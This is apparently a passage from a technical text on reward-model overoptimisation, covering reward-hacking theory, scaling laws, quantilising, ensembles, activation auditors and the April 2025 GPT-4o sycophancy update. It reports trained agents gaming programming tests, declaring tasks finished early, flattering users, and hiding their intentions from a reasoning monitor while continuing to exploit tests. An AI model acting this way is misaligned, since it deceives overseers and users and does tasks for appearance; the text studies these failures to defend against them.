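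$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a \hat H(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}$$

The term $\nabla_a \hat H$ is the slope of the predicted rating, or how much the rating changes when the action changes slightly. People rate only the actions themselves, so a predictor can match their ratings closely and still slope the wrong way between the rated actions.

Suppose the best grip force is 10 newtons, and the true rating for a force of $a$ newtons is $1 - 0.02(a-10)^2$. The predictor adds an error of $0.08(a-10)$, which is zero at the best force and small nearby. The actor learns to use 12 newtons, where the predicted rating is 1.08 and the true rating is 0.92. If it could choose only 5, 10 or 15 newtons, the predicted ratings would be 0.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and it would choose 10. But if the best force were 12.5 newtons, limiting it to those three settings would lower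 its true rating by 0.125, even with a perfect predictor.

Every quantity that the agent controls gives it another way to raise its predicted rating. A plan that moves seven joints at each of 20 steps contains 140 numbers. If the agent can gain an undeserved 0.01 by adjusting each number, and these gains add up, the predicted rating ends up 1.4 too high.

Researchers encountered this problem earlier with value functions. TD3, a 2018 algorithm, trains two value functions and uses the lower estimate as the training target. It also adds a little random noise to the action when it computes that target, so that a narrow peak in the estimate has less effect. Both methods can also be used with rating predictors, although two predictors fitted to the same ratings may share mistakes.

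Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the damage with a planner that samples continuous actions instead of following a gradient. The planner starts from a plan of 20 actions proposed by a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, and adds random noise to make 256 versions. A model fitted to comparisons between pairs of clips scores each version. The planner then averages the versions, weighting each in proportion to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, and carries out the first action of the average. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the planner optimise the score more strongly, as a smaller $\beta$ did in the formula for KL penalties.

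The table shows the true return for a simulated runner called HalfCheetah and for two tasks with a simulated robot arm. A program supplied the synthetic comparisons, and 86% to 88% of them agreed with the true ranking.

| Task and source of the score | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, true reward | 884 | 980 |
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons | 480 | 262 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic comparisons | 707 | 504 |
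| Opening a drawer, 2,000 synthetic comparisons | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic comparisons | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 synthetic comparisons | 977 | 319 |

More comparisons made hard search safe for the drawer but not for the plate. One of the researchers also compared 300 pairs of drawer clips by eye, and the preferences this person expressed matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Using the model trained on these comparisons, the planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search. At every setting with $\lambda$ at or below 0.1, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the imitating policy opened it every time without any search. Accurate comparisons of recorded clips therefore did not make the model accurate on the plans that the planner generated.

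### Finer actions in a traffic simulation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the precision of an agent's actions. The agent set the acceleration of self-driving cars in a traffic simulation, and they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. The true reward depended on commuting time and smooth driving. As they made the rounding finer, the true reward fell but the reward that the agent maximised stayed roughly the same, so a developer watching only the maximised reward would have missed the decline.

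Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards by hand. Their experiment therefore shows how precision interacts with a badly chosen formula, and a predictor's errors might behave differently. One of their formulas used average speed in place of commuting time. Larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road from joining the motorway. This kept the average speed high because traffic on the main road never had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car could not finish their commute.

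A short list of actions did not prevent exploitation in another of their simulations, where an agent managing an epidemic could only tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions each day. Its hand-written reward left out the political backlash against restrictions, and larger networks earned a lower true reward than smaller ones. Three choices a day allow about 200 trillion sequences in a month, so a small set of actions can still produce a huge set of policies.

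### How much behaviour to rate at once

The designer also decides how much behaviour counts as one action. For a language model, one action could be a word, a reply or a plan that takes many replies to carry out.

A single word is hard for people to rate. Whether "not" is a good choice depends on the rest of the sentence, which the rater has to guess. Rating every word is also slow, since 1,000 ratings would cover only five replies of 200 words. A whole reply gives the rater something complete to judge, and the rater can see if its first and last paragraphs contradict each other. A plan that takes hours to carry out gives even more context, but the rater may skim it or look only at the result, and so miss a harmful step among dozens of useful ones.

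Ratings are also harder to predict for larger units of action. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, an agent that chooses one step at a time compares 10 predictions per step, whereas one that chooses whole plans has $10^{20}$ to pick from. Ratings of a few thousand plans would cover almost none of them. An agent that chooses step by step can still carry out any of these plans, but the predictor only has to rank 10 actions in the current situation, provided that the ratings already take later consequences into account. MONA, the myopic method described earlier, depends on the same condition.

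A sensible rule is to make each action the largest unit that people can judge reliably. With larger units, each task needs fewer ratings and raters have to guess less about what the agent will do next, but a unit can become too long or complicated to check. The developer can look for this limit by planting known faults in replies and plans of increasing length and counting how many the raters find. If raters find 19 of 20 faults in single replies but only 12 of 20 in ten-reply plans, they should rate single replies.

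*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) offers some evidence on step size, though its rewards came from a program. It trained a vision-language model to navigate a simulated phone interface by clicking icons. One method scored each action against a reference answer, and another gave a single point for reaching the target page. Models trained either way completed about 17% of test tasks at the first attempt. But on routes that needed seven clicks, the model trained on the final result succeeded within five attempts 8.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the model trained on single steps. The comparison does not isolate step size, because the model trained on single steps practised on recorded routes while the other explored the interface.

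### Actions that end the episode

Training on the final result also produced an exploit in the phone interface. Besides clicking, the model could declare the task complete, and in one version of the training it learned to do this too early. Its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose sharply. According to the paper, this happened because the reward depended mainly on the model's last output. Successful attempts normally end with the model declaring the task complete, so it learned to do that without learning the clicks that should come first. The researchers fixed this by keeping mostly click actions in the set. The reward then rose gradually, and output length stayed stable.

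A rating predictor can cause the same trouble, because overrating an action that ends the episode does more harm than overrating an ordinary one. The kitchen robot wastes a step if it wipes a clean counter, but it abandons the rest of the job if it declares the kitchen tidy too early. If the predictor has an independent 1% chance at each step of wrongly ranking "finished" above every other action, the robot has a 39% chance of stopping early in a 50-step job. Requiring it to choose "finished" twice in a row would not help much, because the kitchen, and therefore the prediction, would be the same both times.

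The designer could instead let a person, a timer or a separate sensor end the task. If nothing ends it, the robot may carry on after the job is done and wash clean plates. If the designer keeps the "finished" action, people should rate it in kitchens that look tidy but are not, such as one with dishes in the oven. Other actions that nobody can undo, such as throwing food away, need the same targeted ratings.

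### Why large sets of policies are exploitable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a flawed reward is completely safe to maximise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. They call the pair hackable if some two policies satisfy

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

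so that improving the policy by one measure makes it worse by the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If its reward counts only the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both other rooms, which would be worth twice as much. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Limiting the robot to fewer policies can make the attic-only reward safe too. If the battery lasted for exactly one room, the robot would clean the attic, which is worth as much to the owner as either other room.

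Allowing the robot to choose at random brings the danger back. Suppose it has three plans with true values of 2, 1 and 0, and a flawed reward scores them 3, 1 and 0, which preserves their order. If the robot can also randomise, it could follow the best plan 45% of the time and the worst plan 55% of the time. This mixture has a true value of 0.9, which is worse than the middle plan's 1, but its expected flawed reward is 1.35, which is higher than the middle plan's 1.

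Skalse and colleagues prove that when a set of policies contains an open subset, a flawed reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Roughly, a set contains an open subset if it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without the policy leaving the set. The theorem still applies if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed, because these sets also contain open subsets.

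*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) generalises the result. At any policy, each objective has a gradient, the direction of change that raises its value fastest. If two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one objective and lowers the other. The paper proves that if the gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero, the two objectives rank all policies identically. The argument covers errors in a learned model of the environment as well as in the reward, so it also applies to an agent that plans inside a learned simulator.

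A finite set of policies need not be exploitable. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any such set and any true reward, some other reward ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair or giving them all the same value. The 2026 paper corrects this slightly by excluding sets in which the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) all lie on one line. But the theorem guarantees only that a safe flawed reward exists, and a predictor fitted to human ratings may not be one. For learned simulators, the 2026 paper gives a finite set of policies on which no such guarantee holds.

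Under the theorems, a reversal counts even if it is tiny or training is unlikely to reach it. In the example with three plans, an agent that fully maximised the flawed reward would choose the best plan. Skalse and colleagues therefore stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking. The 2026 paper also analyses a looser standard for learned simulators, under which a reversal counts only if both objectives differ by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01 (in total variation distance), and the tolerance is 1 point of return, exploitation is impossible on any set of policies when $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most 11, which corresponds to a discount factor $\gamma$ of up to about 0.91.

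### Very large sets of outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that can bring about an enormous number of outcomes. They prove that an objective that scores outcomes must contain a certain amount of information about what the designer wants, or a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising it. The minimum is

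$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}(v \,\|\, u)$$

Here $v$ is the value below which the result counts as catastrophic, and $u$ is slightly more than the value an agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary objective. The KL divergence compares two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $u$. Each outcome has an average probability, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the largest of these averages. With $v = 0.5$ and $u = 0.01$, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the designer's preferences.

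The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, but a rating predictor works by generalising between outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that this kind of generalisation would not help much, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Their result also does not cover objectives that score actions directly, such as approval.

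Restricting the agent's actions weakens the bound, because with few enough actions even maximising an arbitrary objective does little damage. As the set of actions shrinks, $u$ rises towards $v$ and the required information falls towards zero. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a flawed objective can produce valuable results if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount, though they note that such limits reduce what the agent can achieve.

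### What a restricted set costs

How much return an agent loses by restricting its actions depends on how good the predictor is. In Bakshi and Bose's HalfCheetah task, the imitating policy alone had a true return of 412. Hard search with the true reward raised this to 980, so restricting the agent to imitation would have lost more than half of the possible return. With the model fitted to crowd-sourced comparisons, gentle search reached only 480 and hard search fell to 262, so imitation alone was 68 points worse than gentle search but 150 points better than hard search. A large set of actions helps little without enough data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in a simplified model that the number of comparisons caps the gain from choosing among responses.

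Removing an action can also remove the good behaviour that depends on it. If the designer stops the kitchen robot from picking up glasses, the robot can no longer drop them, but it cannot put them away either.

A designer can lessen this problem by starting with a small set of actions and enlarging it in stages. Before each enlargement, people rate the new actions, including those with the highest predicted ratings, in the situations where the agent is likely to use them. If people's ratings are well below the predictions, the designer leaves the new actions out until the predictor has been trained on more ratings.

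## Deciding how hard to optimise and when to collect new ratings

More ratings make a predictor more accurate, but people have limited time to provide them. At some point a developer has to train against the predictor as it is and decide how far the policy may move from its starting point. Stopping too early misses improvements that the predictor could have guided the agent to, while training for too long lowers the true rating even as the predicted rating keeps rising.

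### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) traced this pattern in GPT-3-series language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and treated the large model's score as the true quality of the result.

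They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With quality at the start set to zero, the average true score for best-of-$n$ followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much real improvement the predictor offers, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept these two because they fitted the results. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

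The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

At twice the distance where the true score peaks, which is four times the KL divergence, the gain in true score has disappeared. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so best-of-100 has a divergence of $4.61 - 0.99$, or about 3.6 nats, and its square root, $d$, is 1.9. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The true score then peaks at 1 with about 147 candidates and falls to 0.81 with 10,000. It returns to zero only at about 24 million candidates, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$.

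Individual questions follow the curve less neatly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100, its top answer was a passage about tornadoes, which the large model scored much lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, and the large model scored that above the sponge. The large model, which stood in for human judgement, therefore made mistakes too.

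Larger predictors gave higher true scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every predictor size, but $\beta$ fell as the predictor grew. The true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a lower $\beta$ moves the peak to a larger $d$. With $\alpha$ at 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.4 to 1.8. More data also helped, but predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not make up for having too few. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

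A KL divergence that is safe for one optimisation method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, though the two methods looked more alike when compared at equal predicted scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

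### How much improvement the ratings can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule in which the attainable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$, which represents how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

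$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the data. The starting policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so the reward $R$ of its choice is normally distributed. A standard inequality relates averages under two policies to the divergence between them. For any $t > 0$, it gives

$$t\Delta \le K + \ln \mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{t(R-\mu)}\right] \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

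where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under the starting policy. Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the second limit, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which an average of at most $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of $Z$, the largest amount by which any suitable, compared response beats the mean, or zero if none does. Then

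$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and again choosing the best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a predictor that come within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the combined limit when both budgets are large. They compare every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals the ranking of the whole set.

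Collecting more data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. With full overlap between prompts ($p = 1$), going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 38%, from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$. To use the extra data, the policy also needs a larger KL budget, 14.5 nats instead of 7.6. Another tenfold increase in comparisons would raise the limit by less than 8%. If only 1% of responses suit each prompt, the limits are lower, but the same thousandfold increase in comparisons raises them by 80%.

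To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model judge pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They fitted predictors with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they then increased $n$ in best-of-$n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true score that each predictor reached. For the smallest predictor, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in $M$ explained only 57%, but a line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the results could not distinguish $\ln M$ from $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearer for the larger predictors. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were wrong.

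These results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula, because each fit had a free slope and intercept. None of the labels came from people, and the experiment reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy. The limit also applies only when the developer chooses comparisons without knowing which responses are good. The theory does not yet cover collecting human ratings of the trained policy's behaviour, which adds data where the predictor's mistakes matter most.

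### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty made the policy converge sooner. The penalty also raised the predicted score at any given distance without raising the true score, so they left it out of their other experiments. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

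The penalty also doesn't depend on what kind of change the policy makes. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little increase in KL divergence. Suppose a language model flatters the user in 10% of its replies. If it starts to flatter the user in every reply and changes nothing else, its KL divergence from the original model is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, which is less than that of best-of-100. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also prevent many useful changes.

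A penalty also does not correct the predictor. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge for this reason, and notes that some large training runs now succeed without one. But its clearest example used rewards from fixed rules, so the policy had no learned predictor to exploit.

How a developer applies the penalty can also affect the true reward. A developer can periodically reset the penalty's reference to the current policy. Each round multiplies an outcome's probability by the earlier factor $e^{s/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the penalty's weight, so in theory $k$ rounds give the same policy as one run with weight $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the predicted scores did match, but the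 true reward was significantly higher with the resets. KL divergence from the original policy is therefore an incomplete measure of the damage from optimisation.

Early stopping needs a measure of true quality, because the predicted score usually keeps rising after true quality peaks. The developer can save the policy at intervals, have people rate a sample from each saved version, and keep the best one. The timing of the peak depends on the flaw being exploited. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and true performance in three settings. When the model learned to abandon correct answers because a user disagreed, the two rose together for a long time before they diverged. When it learned to write longer summaries, true performance peaked early and then declined slowly. When it learned to pass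 visible programming tests without solving the problem, true performance soon collapsed. Widely spaced checks could miss such a collapse. Stopping early would not have helped in the cupboard example, where the robot's harmful near-misses were most common partway through optimisation.

### Quantilising

An agent can also limit optimisation by choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called such an agent a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

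A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of behaviour, such as recordings of people doing the task. It ranks this behaviour by predicted rating and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No behaviour becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If $c$ is any harm that is never negative, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c]$$

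Suppose people start a kitchen fire in one session out of 100,000. A robot that copies a random session from the 1% the predictor rates highest will start a fire in at most one session out of 1,000, however badly the predictor misjudges fires. Best-of-100 has the same guarantee if it draws its candidates from the trusted distribution, because it also makes any behaviour at most 100 times as likely.

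*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested quantilising on a small grid. Up to four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Conventional learners could not overcome the false reward, but quantilising helped. A random choice among the high-scoring squares is worth 0.72 on average with four goals, but only 0.45 with one. Quantilising therefore relies on good options outnumbering bad ones among those that score highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

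*Embedded Agency* also asks where the trusted distribution comes from and how to choose $q$. Lowering $q$ tends to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. The guarantee is also weak against mistakes that people often make, so the predictor has to recognise those. *When to use quantilization* explicitly assumes that a teacher specifying the reward may forget some failures, but not the ones they often commit. Finally, the agent has to quantilise over whole plans, because picking from the top 10% of actions at each of 20 steps could make a harmful sequence up to $10^{20}$ times as likely.

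### Ensembles and pessimism

The controls so far treat every departure from the starting policy alike. A pessimistic agent instead lowers the predicted rating where the prediction is unreliable. One way to judge reliability is to use an ensemble, a set of predictors trained from different starting weights or on different parts of the data.

Suppose five predictors rate balancing a plate on the kettle at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and all rate putting it in the cupboard close to 7. The kettle has the higher average, 8, but if the robot subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the kettle's score drops to 6.4 and the robot chooses the cupboard. If all five predictors had wrongly rated the kettle at 8, the standard deviation would have been zero and the robot would have chosen the kettle.

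Shared mistakes of this kind limit ensembles. In the programming setting, Beigi and colleagues found that averaging several reward models reduced the share of solutions that gamed the tests from 57% to 41%. Retraining a reward model on examples where two models disagreed lowered it further, to 36%. They think this method missed many exploits because both models had learned the same biases from their training data.

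Pessimism does not require several predictors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trained a second network to reproduce the internal features that a reward model computes for ordinary responses. The second network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a 3-billion-parameter language model used these scores for best-of-$n$.

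| Test | Reward model, best $n$ | Reward model, $n=512$ | With penalty, $n=512$ | Penalty alone, $n=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it on the other tests, although the second network had trained only on GSM8K problems. The last column shows the results of picking the most ordinary response without using the reward model's score. This worked better than the combination on two of the three tests, so much of the benefit came from avoiding strange answers, and the reward model added little. Pessimism of this kind would also reject an excellent but unusual answer.

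### Rating the current policy's behaviour

Collecting new human ratings is the only control here that gives the predictor new information. The developer trains the policy for a while, has people rate what it now does, refits the predictor and continues. Once the policy balances a plate on the kettle every time, a single new rating exposes a mistake that hundreds of earlier ratings could easily have missed. Without such corrections, the policy can keep exploiting the predictor's mistakes, as happened with the frozen predictors in Atari.

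Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. Suppose the developer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and collects fresh ratings for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances add up, the final true score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\left(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta \ln k\right)$$

so collecting ratings in stages adds $\beta d \ln k$. In their runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps, and evenly spaced rounds of rating would each cover about the same distance. Taken literally, the formula implies that four rounds quadruple the highest attainable score. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. New ratings also leave the loss that $\alpha$ captures, which comes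 from ordinary random error in the predictions.

Collecting new ratings takes human time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method meant to adapt the reward model to the policy without new labels. R2M feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model. After each round of training, it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preferred and a rejected response, and updates the last part of the reward model to match. On a test of dialogue quality, R2M raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points.

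However, the preferences R2M trains on come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model gives a flattering reply the top score, the update uses that reply as the preferred example and may strengthen the mistake. R2M can help the reward model keep up with a changing policy, but it cannot detect when people dislike a reply that the reward model scores highly. A developer could use it between rounds of human rating, but should not use it to replace them.

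### Auditors that read the predictor's activations

A reward model computes thousands of internal numbers, its activations, and reduces them to one score. Beigi and colleagues tested whether the activations can be used to tell good responses from exploits when the scores can't. They trained one language model, the hacker, to get high scores from a frozen reward model while avoiding detection. They trained a second network, the auditor, to distinguish the hacker's exploits from good responses using the reward model's activations.

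Among high-scoring responses, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for good responses and 0.89 for exploits. The auditor's estimated probability that a response was genuine averaged 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits. To train the final policy, Beigi and colleagues multiplied each score by a power of this probability. With a power of 2, a response keeps 79% of its score at a probability of 0.89 and only 4% at 0.21. A developer whose ratings can be negative would have to change this rule, because shrinking a negative score towards zero improves it.

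The table compares methods on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The sycophancy rate measures how often the model gave in to a user who wrongly disagreed with it.

| Training | Sycophancy rate (%) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 44.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 67.6 | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 |
| With an averaged ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 |
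| With a reward model retrained on the hacker's exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 |
| With the auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 |

The auditor removed most of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness, whereas the KL penalty and the ensemble lost much of the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits helped less, so the auditor's advantage did not come only from the extra data.

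An auditor trained on one kind of exploit may miss another. Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, but in most cases they did about as well as guessing when transferred to or from test gaming. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations. Beigi and colleagues kept the reward model and the auditor frozen while they trained the final policy, and they note that the method may not catch failures that come from the human preferences themselves.

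### Signs of exploitation during training

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a predicted score that rises while fresh human ratings stay flat or fall. A widening gap between the two is not enough, because it can occur while the agent is still improving. In the earlier example with independent errors, only 80% of a predicted gain was real. The developer also needs enough ratings to detect a fall. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, collecting 200 at each of two checkpoints gives the difference between their averages a standard error of 0.1, so a fall of 0.2 is just detectable. With 50 ratings at each, the standard error is 0.2, and the same fall would be hard to distinguish from noise.

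An average can also hide exploitation that affects only some outputs. If 5% of outputs get worse by 2 points, the average falls by only 0.1. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the share of outputs with exploits grew over time, eventually reaching between 26% and 42%. People should therefore rate the highest-scoring outputs as a separate group, as in the check before training.

Growing disagreement among predictors suggests that the policy has reached behaviour that the ratings do not cover. Developers can measure this disagreement at every step without using anyone's time, but at least one of the predictors should be kept out of training. If the policy is rewarded for keeping disagreement low, it may learn to do so without behaving any better. Wang and colleagues describe this problem in programming agents. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning was good at catching exploits,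 but when developers used it in training, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept exploiting the tests.

A third warning sign is that the policy's behaviour becomes less varied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without a KL penalty, a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The R2M researchers also saw responses to the same prompt become more alike late in training. A developer can look for repeated openings or nearly identical plans across different tasks. Good training also makes behaviour less varied. For example, a robot that has learned where the plates go will put them there every time. People therefore have to look at the behaviour the policy has settled on to judge whether the loss of variety is a problem.

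When these signs appear, the developer can return to the last saved policy that people rated well, add ratings of the new behaviour and refit the predictor. The old exploits should stay in the data. Beigi and colleagues kept a store of up to 1,000 past exploits that the auditor had failed to catch. When they reduced the store to 250, the final policy gamed the programming tests in 25% of cases instead of 18%.

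## When the ratings themselves are wrong

New ratings correct a predictor only if people notice what is wrong with the behaviour they rate. The owner who gave +1 for a clear counter, without noticing the dirty dishes hidden in the oven, will give +1 again next week. Even a perfect predictor of this owner's ratings would therefore train the robot to hide dishes.

### Why more ratings of the same kind do not help

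Let $R$ be the score an action deserves under the intended objective, and suppose each rating is

$$h = R + b + e$$

where $b$ is a mistake that all the raters share, such as not looking in the oven, and $e$ is a random slip that averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$. If $N$ people rate the action and the predictor outputs their average, its typical (root mean squared) distance from the deserved score is

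$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

With $b = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the error is 0.608 for 25 ratings and 0.600 for 2,500, so a hundred times as much data removes about 1% of it. Held-out ratings contain the same $b$, so the error measured on them can look very low throughout. Only ratings with a smaller $b$ would help, and these must come from people who can see more, know more or have less reason to like the bad behaviour.

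### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

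OpenAI trains such models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including this one and others involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

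For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65, even though the individual scores haven't changed. OpenAI gave no figures that separate the effects of its changes, so it is unknown how much the thumbs reward contributed to the problem.

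The checks before release mostly looked good. Standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this check shared a weakness with the new reward. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision.

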